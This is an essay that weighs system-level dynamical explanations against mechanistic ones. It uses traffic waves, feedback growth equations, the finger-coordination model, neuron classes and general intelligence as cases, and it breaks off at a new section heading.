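# System-Level Dynamics and Local Mechanisms as Explanations of Intelligence

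## Two kinds of explanation and the tests for choosing between them

There are two common ways to explain how a complex system behaves. A *system-level explanation* uses variables that describe the whole system and a rule for how they change over time. An explanation by *local mechanism* identifies the parts, what each one does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour of the whole. Philosophers of science have disagreed for decades over whether a system-level account can explain anything by itself or is only a convenient description of what the parts are doing.

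The disagreement matters for the study of intelligence because many well-known theories in that field concern wholes. Psychologists have written equations for coordinated movement that leave out the muscles and nerves. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that self-improving machines would cause an *intelligence explosion*, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. ("Local" here means "belonging to the parts". In debates about AI takeoff it usually means "inside one AI project", which is a different idea.)

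Traffic jams have explanations of both kinds. Drivers on a busy motorway sometimes slow to a crawl and then speed up again without passing an accident or roadworks. Some traffic engineers held that every such jam has a bottleneck that nobody has looked hard enough to find. In 2008 researchers from several Japanese universities built a road with no bottleneck. According to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, they put 22 vehicles on a single-lane circuit 230 metres long and asked drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres per hour. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave formed and travelled backwards round the circuit. Some cars almost stopped, and others accelerated to 40 kilometres per hour to catch up with the car in front.

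One can explain that wave by the density of cars, without mentioning a driver. On the Japanese circuit, the density was about 96 cars per kilometre. A small bunching of cars disperses below a critical density and grows into a jam above it. *Self-Organized Criticality and 1/f Noise in Traffic*, a 1996 study, shows this pattern on a simulated ring road, where every jam in the starting arrangement decays at low density and jams are permanent at high density. Traffic can still flow smoothly on the crowded ring, but a disturbance can cause lasting jams.

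A local mechanism also explains the wave. Drivers cannot instantly match the speed of the car ahead. When one car slows a little, the gap behind it shrinks, and the next driver has to brake to a slightly lower speed to restore it. Each driver behind brakes harder than the last, until one stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam one at a time while others join the back, so the jam drifts backwards even though its cars only move forwards. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) reproduces such waves with a model that calculates each car's acceleration separately. The simulated waves travel against the traffic at about 15 kilometres per hour, the typical speed of stop-and-go waves on real motorways.

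These two accounts agree about the facts. A planner who wants to know how many cars a road can carry needs the critical density, while an engineer designing a cruise control that damps traffic waves needs to know how drivers brake. Philosophers disagree about whether the density account would still count as an explanation if nobody knew anything about drivers.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

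A *descriptive model* fits or summarises data without identifying what produces them. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives Ptolemy's astronomy as an example. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky, but nobody now thinks the circles make the planets move. Another example is Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it bends. A person can apply the law without knowing why light bends.

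Craver's main case, a less obvious one, is the set of equations that the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations drew on established physics and chemistry, and researchers can use them to derive many electrical properties of neurons in many species. Hodgkin and Huxley nonetheless insisted that their model was not an explanation. In Craver's view, it became part of one only gradually, as later researchers worked out the underlying mechanisms.

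Successful prediction is not enough for explanation either. For much of the twentieth century, the leading view was that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature and the circumstances. Povich describes a problem with this view in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*. A falling barometer reliably predicts bad weather, so by this standard the barometer seems to be part of the explanation of the storm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a flagpole. One can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

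This history poses a problem for system-level theories of the mind. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel argued that some of these theories fit the older, law-based conception of explanation better than the mechanistic one, though he still thought them a valuable complement to mechanistic work. A stricter mechanist would say that they, like Snell's law, describe a regularity without explaining it.

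The hard case is the gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers it a general description of how gases behave, which therefore cannot explain why a gas expands when heated. But the gas law differs importantly from the barometer, because pushing down a barometer's needle does not cause a storm, whereas compressing a gas at constant temperature does raise its pressure, by an amount that can be calculated from the law.

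### What would change under an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward based a general account of causation and explanation, known as *interventionism*, on that difference. *Mechanistic Explanation* (Woodward, 2013) says that X causes Y, in given background conditions, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. An intervention is an ideal experimental manipulation that changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. A randomised drug trial approximates one. On this account, explaining an outcome means identifying what it depends on, well enough to say how it would have differed if those factors had been different.

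The account handles irrelevant facts well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain why he didn't become pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them either.

Causal relationships also differ in how well they hold up when other conditions change, which Woodward calls their stability. Having more than forty repeats of a certain sequence in the Huntingtin gene leads to Huntington's disease in nearly all environments and across nearly all variation in a person's other genes. Hooke's law, by which a spring's pull grows in proportion to its stretch, holds over a modest range and fails when the spring breaks. On Woodward's account, both relationships can figure in explanations even though neither is a universal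 law of nature.

None of this favours the parts over the whole in advance. One protein with a particular structure may make the difference to an outcome, or the overall pattern of connections in a network may, whatever the connections are made of. Woodward compares two sorts of system. One is a contraption in the style of the cartoonist Rube Goldberg, in which turning the handle of a toy cash register turns a page thirteen steps later. Cutting any string ruins the whole sequence, though each link is fairly dependable on its own. The sensible way to understand such a device is link by link.

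Bacteria are the opposite case. They swim towards attractive chemicals and then adapt, so that their movement stops depending on how much of the chemical surrounds them. In one model, this adaptation requires a precise balance of biochemical quantities, and a modest change in the level of the enzyme CheR destroys it. In a rival model, by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, the number of active receptors adjusts until two opposing reactions run at the same rate, and adaptation occurs over a wide range of enzyme levels. Experiments favour the second model. The exact amount of enzyme makes little difference to whether the bacteria adapt, so an explanation of adaptation should not focus on it.

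Woodward concludes that a system-level account can be a genuine explanation when it identifies something the outcome depends on and that dependence holds under a range of other changes. Whether an account of a given system meets these conditions is an empirical question.

One objection to this even-handedness is that if explaining means answering questions about what would have been different, the most detailed account should always be the best, since it answers the most questions. The usual reply is that the cause cited should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it is described in no more detail than the effect requires. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that this reply fails. Proportionality as its defenders define it cannot be used to choose between levels, and the stronger version they may have in mind favors explanations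 so abstract that they are nearly empty.

Woodward's later answer, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that fine detail can become irrelevant once one knows the value of a coarser variable. Lung cancer illustrates another reason to use a coarser variable. Each carcinogen in smoke accounts for a subset of cases, while smoking accounts for most of them and is what doctors try to change. I find no general rule here for choosing a level, and Franklin-Hall seems right that interventionism does not contain one, so researchers have to show for each system that the finer detail is irrelevant.

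### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) divided explanation differently, into three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top, *computational* level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because the rules people expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, and so on) define addition and no other operation. The middle level is *representation and algorithm*, such as Arabic numerals and carrying the one. The bottom level is the *hardware*, which may be gears, transistors or a child's pencil. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so the same algorithm can run on very different machines.

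Marr thought neuroscientists had neglected the top level. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, when aerodynamics is needed to make sense of feathers. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr described four levels and argued that a theory of the whole system usually comes before an account of its components, as thermodynamics did in physics.

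Povich points out that Marr's levels, which are easy to confuse with wholes and parts, are better understood as levels of description. The sum a cash register computes is not made of transistors in the way a traffic jam is made of cars. Marr's top level also concerns the task a system performs and why it suits that task, whereas a system-level explanation needs a rule for how the system changes over time.

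### Growth that feeds on itself

Many system-level explanations of growth rest on a *feedback loop*, an arrangement in which a system's output becomes an input to its own next step. A simple equation covers a large family of such loops:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the capability of a technology, and dA/dt is its growth rate. The positive constant k sets the overall pace. The power p, the *growth exponent*, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the current level of A. When p = 0, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year.

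Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. When p = 1, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though A still grows without limit. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

Take p = 2 and k = 1, with A = 1 at the start. The equation is then dA/dt = A². Dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives −1/A = t − 1, where the −1 on the right comes from the starting value. Rearranged, this is

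A = 1/(1 − t)

A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. These doublings take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a unit of time, and the infinite series adds up to 1. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero, and A is infinite. Mathematicians call this a *finite-time singularity*. For any p above 1 and any starting value A₀, the singularity occurs at t = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p − 1)).

The table shows when A reaches various sizes for three growth exponents, again with k = 1 and A = 1 at the start.

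| Growth exponent | A = 2 | A = 4 | A = 8 | A = 1,000 | A infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 3.66 | 61.2 | never |
| p = 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 6.91 | never |
| p = 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.999 | t = 1 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before the singularity, when something the equation omits takes over. It is also hard to tell from data which side of the threshold a system is on. With p = 1.01, the singularity arrives at t = 100. At t = 5, that curve has reached about 169 and the pure exponential about 148, but a slightly different k or measurement noise would hide the gap.

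A feedback loop can settle instead of running away, as the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine was designed to do. As Bechtel describes it, a spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and swings two weighted arms outwards. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve. If it runs too slowly, they fall and the valve opens.

Self-reinforcing loops can also fade. If each improvement enables another that is half as large, a first gain of 1 leads to gains of 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. If each further improvement is nine tenths as large, the total approaches 10. The total grows without limit only if each round produces at least as much as the last, and even then a ceiling may stop the growth. If A grows in proportion to A(1 − A/1,000), its growth rate is 99 per cent of the exponential rate at A = 10 and half of it at A = 500, and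 growth stops at A = 1,000. An observer who saw only the early part could reasonably conclude that the growth was exponential.

How fast A grows depends on the loop's *generation time*, which is how long one round takes. A loop that adds 10 per cent per round multiplies A by 1.1 in a year if a round takes a year, and by about 142 if a round takes a week.

The traffic jam shows several of these outcomes. Braking causes more braking, which is a reinforcing loop. On an emptier road the disturbance dies out, and on a crowded one it grows until cars stop, because they can't go any slower.

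### Five tests

Five tests help determine whether a system-level account explains a phenomenon or only describes it. The tests come from different sources, and an account may pass some and fail others.

The *intervention* test, which follows directly from Woodward, is whether anyone has altered the supposed cause and seen the outcome change. Biologists mapped the gene network of the early sea urchin embryo by disrupting one gene at a time and recording which others responded. In later traffic experiments, physicists varied the density of cars on an indoor circuit and saw both smooth flow and jams at intermediate densities. Nobody can rerun the history of the world economy, so the evidence for some of the largest claims about growth comes from natural variation instead of experiments and is weaker.

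A regularity passes the *stability* test if it still holds when the parts beneath it change. The simulated drivers in the 1996 ring-road study and those in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* follow different rules, but both sets produce jams once the road is crowded. A regularity that holds only for the parts present when it was measured may be only a summary of those parts.

The *parts* test requires the variables in a model to match real components. A slide rule fails this test as a model of how most people multiply, even if its answers match theirs. As Craver points out, they do not multiply by sliding two logarithmic scales past each other. Traffic density is not itself a component, but it does better on this test than one might expect because it determines the average gap between cars, which drivers respond to.

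The *measure* test is whether the conclusion still holds when ability is measured on a different scale. Suppose a program's ability, expressed as the number of questions it answers per mistake, follows the curve A = 1/(1 − t) from the worked example and so becomes infinite at t = 1. Its mistakes per question are then 1 − t, a straight line that reaches zero also at t = 1. The same program shows explosive growth on the first scale and steady progress towards a perfect score on the second. Anyone who claims explosive growth therefore needs a reason to prefer that scale, for instance that the quantity it measures is the one that feeds back into further growth.

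The final test, the *forecast* test, asks whether anyone predicted something risky in advance. *Deterministic Models for Traffic Jams*, from 1993, left open which of its results would hold for real vehicles and drivers. By 2008, real drivers had formed jams on an open circuit much as simulated drivers had. The prediction was moderately risky, since everybody knew that jams occur but it was uncertain whether they would occur without a bottleneck. Passing this test shows less than failing it, because a wrong theory can also forecast well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did.

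A committed mechanist would rank the parts test first. Craver holds that a model explains only if its components correspond to components of the real mechanism. He and David Kaplan later made this demand precise as the model-to-mechanism-mapping rule. A committed dynamicist would start with stability. On the usual view, as Zednik (2011) characterises it, dynamicists look for mathematical regularities in how cognition unfolds over time. A dynamicist takes the same regularity appearing in systems with very different parts as evidence that the parts are not what matters. Ross defends an explanation of this sort in neuroscience and argues that the mechanist framework cannot accommodate it.

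The two camps are closer than the rankings make them seem. Povich notes that mechanists and their critics both expect an explanation to answer questions about what would have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when a regularity holds across very different parts, one naturally wants to know why, rather than leave it as a coincidence. A dynamicist who can explain this has a much stronger case than one who can only show that the model fits the data.

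Simplicity and unifying power also deserve some weight. An equation with many adjustable constants can fit almost any data, so a good fit with few constants is better evidence that the equation describes something real. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *Phenomena and Mechanisms* traces, through the philosophy of physics, a long tradition of explaining a regularity by deriving it from more basic laws, as physicists derived the gas law from statistical mechanics.

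Snell's law is about as simple as a law can be, but it is a standard example of a model that only describes. A model can also cover more cases without explaining more. Joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases with the word "and" covers more systems than either law alone, but adds nothing to what we can learn about the pressure of a gas from Boyle's law. Newton's theory of gravity is a real improvement on Galileo's law because it lets us work out, as Galileo's law does not, how fast a body would fall if the Earth were heavier or if the body started far above the surface.

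## Finger movements: can an equation for the whole explain without its parts?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed James Watt's steam-engine governor as a model for the mind. Most cognitive scientists then treated thinking as computation, a series of operations on internal symbols that stand for things in the world. An engineer with the same outlook would have built a governor that worked in repeated stages, with one part to measure the engine's speed, another to compare it with the target and calculate a correction, and a third to move the steam valve. *What else could it be?* (2010), a summary of van Gelder's paper, contrasts this computational solution with Watt's dynamical one, in which the spinning arms and the engine adjust to each other continuously.

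Van Gelder concluded that the governor contains no representation of the engine's speed, and suggested that people might also perform some cognitive tasks without mental representations. His conclusion about the governor is open to doubt, because the arms rise and fall with the speed and the valve responds to them, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by a measurement. But the wider proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) summarized the proposal as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that influence one another's changes over time, with a rule that determines what comes next from the present state. In a passage that Bechtel quotes, van Gelder and Robert Port held that the cognitive system is the nervous system, body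 and environment together, not the brain alone.

People have misdescribed what the governor does, even though all its parts are visible. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that standard accounts, including van Gelder's, describe it as keeping the engine at a constant speed. Suppose a mill owner attaches another loom. The engine now needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. For that, the governor's arms have to hang lower, which they do only if the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore settles at a slightly lower speed. Weinberger argues that the governor's job is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the load, which it can do only because the speed is free to vary. An experimenter who held the speed fixed would break the connection between load and steam. This complicates the intervention test for any feedback system,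 since the result depends on which variable the experimenter manipulates.

A governor is not a mind, though, and anyone can find its parts without an equation. Dynamicists needed an example from human behaviour, and their standard one is a finger-movement exercise.

### The switch

A person holds out both index fingers and moves them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, so that one finger flexes while the other extends. As the person speeds up, the fingers at some point switch spontaneously to a mirror-image pattern, in which both flex and then both extend. They stay in that pattern if the person slows down again. Someone who starts with the mirror-image pattern doesn't switch out of it at any speed. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso introduced the experiment, and Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, report that generations of students have since repeated it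 in class.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, described the switch with a single equation that leaves out muscles, nerves and even the position of each finger. Its only variable is the *relative phase*, written φ, which is how far apart the two fingers are in their cycles. When they flex together, φ = 0. When they alternate, they are half a cycle apart and φ = π, or 180 degrees. The rule is

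dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive and stay fixed as long as the speed does. The ratio b/a is large when the fingers move slowly and shrinks as they speed up.

Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so either pattern would continue for ever if nothing disturbed it. What matters is whether a small error shrinks or grows. Suppose the fingers are alternating with a small error ε, so that φ = π + ε. Then sin φ is approximately −ε and sin 2φ is approximately 2ε. Substituting these gives

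dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = (a − 4b)ε

The error shrinks when 4b is larger than a, or when b/a is above 1/4. Below 1/4 the error grows, so the fingers leave the alternating pattern. Near φ = 0 the same calculation gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, so errors in the mirror-image pattern shrink at every speed.

Fuchs and Kelso picture the state of the fingers as a ball in a landscape with a deep valley at φ = 0 and a shallower one at φ = π. Speeding up flattens the shallow valley until the ball rolls into the deep one. Slowing down restores the shallow valley, but the ball can't climb out of the deep one, so the fingers don't go back to alternating.

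### What the equation predicted

Kelso had reported the switch in 1981 and 1984, and he and his colleagues wrote the equation to reproduce it. As Fuchs and Kelso acknowledge, a model that only reproduces what its makers built into it isn't worth much. The figure of 1/4 is also a weak test, because speed doesn't appear in the equation, so the equation alone can't be used to predict the rate, in cycles per second, at which a person will switch.

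A better test compares the model with its main rival, the idea that the brain stores a program for each movement and switches programs when the speed gets too high. Fuchs and Kelso liken this to an automatic gearbox, which need not become unsteady before it changes gear. If the alternating pattern is instead losing its stability, there should be signs of instability before the switch.

The table shows two of them for alternating fingers, with a = 1. The recovery time is how long a small error takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. The last column gives the smallest sudden shift in phase that switches the fingers to the mirror-image pattern.

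| b/a | Recovery time | Shift that causes a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 71° |
| 0.50 | 1 | 60° |
| 0.30 | 5 | 34° |
| 0.26 | 25 | 16° |
| 0.25 | no recovery | any |

As a first warning, the fingers should take longer to recover from a nudge as they approach the critical speed. The rhythm should also become more erratic, because random disturbances from muscles and nerves accumulate when they die away slowly. If the noise stays equally strong, the approximation above makes the typical error five times as large at b/a = 0.26 as at 0.50. People should often switch before the ratio reaches 1/4, because close to that value a modest random disturbance is enough to cause the switch.

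Experimenters have found all of this, according to Fuchs and Kelso, who call the agreement remarkable. Kelso helped devise the model, so he is hardly a neutral judge, and not every success was predicted in advance. *A stochastic theory of phase transitions in human hand movement* (1986) added random noise to the equation, and the result fit very well with experiments that Kelso and John Scholz had done the year before. The paper also made new predictions.

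The model's predictions for unequal limbs were riskier. An arm and a leg have different natural rhythms, which adds a constant, δ, to the right-hand side of the equation. For small δ, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the alternating pattern should shift from π by δ, and the mirror-image pattern should shift from 0 by a third as much. If the difference is large enough, neither steady pattern should remain and the limbs should drift past each other. When alternation breaks down, the switch should usually go in one direction round the cycle, whereas with two index fingers both directions are equally likely. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments confirm these effects too.

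I put more weight on these results than on the growing errors before the switch. Slow recovery and growing fluctuations occur in many physical systems that are close to becoming unstable. They are good evidence that the alternating pattern becomes unstable, and so evidence against a simple gearbox, but other equations with the same kind of instability would also predict them.

Versions of the equation also hold for some very different pairs of moving body parts, including the wrist and elbow of one arm and the limbs of two people who watch each other move. No nerve or muscle connects the two people, who coordinate only by sight. This is an impressive result on the stability test, and it makes the parts that the equation leaves out look less important.

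### The mapping rule

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, apply Craver's demand for matching components to the finger model, among others. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes their model-to-mechanism-mapping rule. In a successful explanatory model, "the variables in the model correspond to components, activities, properties, and organizational features" of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components. Kaplan allows that one matching variable and one matching dependency can be enough, but he and Craver also hold that adding relevant mechanistic detail improves an explanation.

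Relative phase is not a part of a hand, but a defender of the finger model could reply that the rule allows organisational features, and that relative phase is how the two fingers' movements are organised in time. If that is enough, however, the rule excludes very little, since most descriptions of a whole describe how some of its parts are arranged. Kaplan and Craver are asking what produces the coordination, which is something other than the fingers themselves.

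The equation applies to fingers because moving fingers behave like coupled oscillators, but, as Zednik (2011) points out in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, it offers no way of telling which other systems do. This is a better reason than tidiness for wanting to know the parts. For example, when a person speeds up from a walk to a run, the legs keep alternating and do not start to hop together. The equation can fit this if b/a stays above 1/4 in running legs, but it gives no reason why it should, whereas an account of balance, muscles and spinal nerves might.

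### Is prediction enough?

Some dynamicists reply that an explanation need not identify parts. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero wrote in 2008 that a model explains a phenomenon if it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. In 2011, Nigel Stepp, Chemero and Michael Turvey argued that dynamical explanations work by showing that a phenomenon could have been predicted from local conditions and law-like principles.

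These claims differ, and the 2008 version is much better. A barometer also lets us predict the weather from a regularity, but it doesn't explain the weather. Nolen (2013) objects in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* that such everyday examples are a poor guide to scientific models, which researchers may fit to one set of data and then test on another. This is a fair point about barometers, but Ptolemy's astronomy was elaborate and predicted new positions of the planets without correctly explaining their motion.

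Predicting what would happen if an experimenter changed the circumstances is a more demanding test, and the barometer fails it. Asking people to move their fingers faster changes the pattern, and nudging one finger has roughly the effect that the equation implies. By Woodward's standard, then, the finger model is more than a description, because it identifies something the pattern depends on. It doesn't explain why speed has this effect, since its users assume that b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

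Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, thinks that prediction, counterfactuals and unifying power are not enough, even together, to make a model explanatory, and adds that dynamical models can also provide understanding. Someone who understands a theory in this sense can see roughly what follows from it without doing the calculation. The ball and the two valleys provide this kind of understanding of finger movements very well. But Ptolemy's circles may have done the same for medieval astronomers' understanding of the planets, so a feeling for how a model behaves cannot be what makes it explanatory.

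### Dynamical models with parts

Zednik responds that philosophers have generalised from one unusual example. He accepts that the finger model derives its results from a law-like regularity and describes no mechanism, but finds that other well-known dynamical models do describe mechanisms.

One of them concerns a mistake that infants make between about seven and twelve months of age. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant retrieves it. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, and the infant reaches for A. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants of this age did not yet know that objects exist independently of their own actions. Esther Thelen and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the memory of earlier reaches biases the infant towards reaching for A again. Their equation tracks how strongly the infant is inclined to reach towards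 each point in space, with separate terms for the layout of the task, the experimenter's cue and the memory of previous reaches. Zednik takes these terms to describe, in outline, the operations of a mechanism.

His other example is a simulated creature built by Randall Beer, with a brain of 14 artificial neurons. Objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Through artificial evolution, it developed a habit of scanning each object by moving from side to side before settling underneath or moving away. Beer explained the scanning by dividing the system in two. The brain and body turn what the creature senses into movement, and the movement changes what it senses next. Beer then traced part of that behaviour to individual neurons. Every part of the simulation was known, so there is little doubt that the same mathematics can describe a mechanism in detail.

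The infant case is harder to classify. In *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*, van Eck (2018) treats the same model as an explanation without a mechanism. The model shows when the memory of earlier reaches makes a difference. Infants are less likely to make the mistake if the two hiding places look different, if there is little or no delay before they reach, or if an adult holds them upright instead of letting them sit. Most of these conditions are features of the task rather than of any mechanism inside the infant. Van Eck has the better argument about what the model explains, because an experimenter can change the infant's posture and see fewer mistakes without knowing which brain areas store the memory. But Zednik is right that the terms in the equation give researchers a reason to look for those areas.

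Kaplan and Bechtel, replying to Stepp, Chemero and Turvey in 2011, called the opposition between dynamics and mechanisms false. Their examples included the daily rhythms of living things. In fruit flies, as Zednik describes the research, the messenger RNA of a gene called *per* and the protein PER form a negative feedback loop. Biologists needed equations as well as these parts, because a list of the parts does not reveal whether the resulting rhythm will persist or fade. Equations published by Albert Goldbeter in 1995 showed that it can persist.

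This is sensible advice for researchers, but as a compromise it rather favors the mechanists. Kaplan and Bechtel hold that a dynamical model that refers to no mechanism may describe and predict but does not explain, which is what the mechanists had claimed from the start. Neither their examples nor Zednik's show that the finger equation explains anything on its own.

### Looking for the parts of the switch

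Haken, Kelso and Bunz began adding the parts to the finger model by deriving their equation from two coupled oscillators, one for each finger. Fuchs and Kelso set out the reasoning behind the oscillators. A finger knocked off its rhythm soon returns to it, which rules out a simple frictionless pendulum. Flexing and extending are close to mirror images of each other, which rules out many possible terms in the equation. The swings also get smaller in proportion as the finger speeds up. Neither of two textbook oscillators, the van der Pol and the Rayleigh, reproduces this pattern alone, but a combination of them does.

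The derivation fills part of the gap left by the original equation. It gives a and b in terms of the coupling between the fingers and the size of their swings. With the coupling Fuchs and Kelso use, smaller swings raise a and lower b. Faster movement therefore lowers b/a, because it comes with smaller swings, and a low enough b/a destroys the alternating pattern.

The coupling is less convincing than the oscillators, which measurements of moving fingers support. Two oscillators joined by an ordinary spring do not produce the right equation. Several more complicated couplings do, but Fuchs and Kelso admit that none of them is very intuitive. Nobody had found these couplings in the nervous system before the modellers chose them, so the only support for them is that they produce the equation they were meant to explain.

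Evidence from the brain is more independent. In 2002 Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues found that activity in two brain areas involved in preparing movements, the premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area, was related to how unstable the finger pattern was. They then disturbed those areas with magnetic pulses. The pulses could shift people from the alternating pattern into the mirror-image pattern but could not shift them out of it. Weaker pulses were enough when the alternating pattern was less stable, as the last column of the table would suggest.

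The experiment links the loss of stability to particular brain areas, but does not show how their neurons produce a or b. Van Eck would say that it doesn't have to, because facts about mechanisms are evidence that a dynamical model has identified real causes and need not be part of the explanation. This view fits the magnetic-pulse experiment well, but it fits the legs of a runner less well, because there the missing mechanism is what we want to know.

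### Explaining why the details do not matter

Ross defends dynamical models more ambitiously. She argues that scientists sometimes want to know why systems with different parts behave alike, and that describing the parts of any one system cannot answer that question.

Her example goes back to 1948, when Alan Hodgkin injected electric current into crab neurons. Some of them, which he called class I, fired slowly when the current was weak and sped up smoothly as it increased. Class II neurons did not fire until the current was stronger, then started abruptly at a rate that changed little with further increases. Researchers have since found class I neurons in rats and crustaceans, and most neurons in the mammalian cortex belong to this class. The molecular parts of class I neurons vary widely. A neuron fires by letting charged atoms through channels in its membrane, and potassium alone has more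 than 100 molecularly distinct channels. A single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel.

Mathematicians can simplify models of these neurons step by step. They first group the many variables by what they do and how fast they do it. Some variables change so quickly that one can replace them with the values they are about to reach, which leaves two variables, one for excitation and one for recovery. In every class I model, the change from rest to repeated firing then has the same geometrical form. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models with this form can be transformed into one equation:

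θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is a position on a circle, and each lap of the circle is one firing of the neuron. The number r represents the input. θ comes to rest if r is negative and keeps going round if r is positive, with each lap taking π/√r units of time. When r is just above zero, the laps are extremely slow, so the neuron can start firing at a very low rate. Quadrupling r doubles the rate.

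This equation fails the mapping rule. As Ross reads it, θ describes the state of the whole neuron and r is an input from outside, so neither corresponds to a part of the mechanism. She concedes that the equation alone might describe class I neurons without explaining their shared behaviour. The equation and the proof together explain it, because the proof shows that one can remove the differences between the models without losing that behaviour.

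Ross takes this account from the philosopher Robert Batterman, who calls such explanations *minimal model explanations*. Batterman separates two questions. The first is why a particular rat neuron fires as it does, and the answer will probably mention its channels. The second is why neurons from rats, crabs and people all fire in the same way, and a list of one animal's channels does little to answer it. Kaplan and Craver had dismissed such similarities as "merely suggestive", since each of the similar phenomena still needs its own explanation. I think Ross is right that neuroscientists reasonably want to explain the similarity itself.

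Ross's argument is less damaging to mechanists than she suggests, though. Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem is about models, so applying it to a crab neuron requires showing that the neuron's channels produce the right kind of transition, and this takes the sort of detailed model that mechanists admire. A mechanist could also say that the neurons do share a mechanism if it is described more abstractly, as a fast process that excites the cell and a slower one that brings it back to rest. Ross's example refutes the strict claim that more relevant detail always makes a better explanation, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that one has to know something about the parts before declaring them irrelevant.

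### How far this helps the finger model

No theorem like Ermentrout and Kopell's supports the finger equation. The equation fits fingers, arms and legs, and pairs of people, but that doesn't show why the differences between these systems don't matter. Kaplan and Craver's phrase "merely suggestive" seems about right here.

Symmetry explains some of the model's success, and this explanation is of Ross's kind. Suppose that the rate at which φ changes depends only on φ, and that the two fingers are interchangeable. Swapping them turns φ into −φ, so it must also reverse the direction in which φ changes. Because the rate also repeats every 2π, it must be zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π. Flexing together and alternating are therefore possible steady patterns for any such pair, whatever connects them. If the limbs are not interchangeable, the steady patterns should shift away from these values, as they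 do with an arm and a leg.

Symmetry does not explain the switch, because it also allows alternation to be stable at every speed, at none, or only at high speeds. For an explanation like the one Ross gives for neurons, someone would have to show that a wide range of oscillators and couplings lose the alternating pattern as they speed up. The spring example is a reason not to expect too much of such a result, because the kind of coupling matters there.

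## Why people good at one mental test tend to be good at others

People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and completing abstract patterns. A correlation measures how closely two scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations between mental tests are nearly always positive, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. It appears in many populations and does not depend on the exact content of the tests.

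As with the finger equation, researchers agree on the mathematical summary but disagree about whether it identifies a cause. The summary is *g*, or general intelligence, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. Statisticians obtain it by factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could account for many correlations. In the simplest version, each score is a mixture of *g* and something specific to the test. If one test correlates with *g* at 0.8 and another at 0.7, the two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

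The arrangement that *Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026) describes as standard has g at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) below it, and many narrow abilities below those. As a summary of performance across mental tests, g predicts health, income and educational success. Spearman thought g also caused that performance, as a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Later researchers have proposed mental processing speed, working memory and brain size instead, but none has won general acceptance as the single cause of g.

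### Abilities that help one another grow

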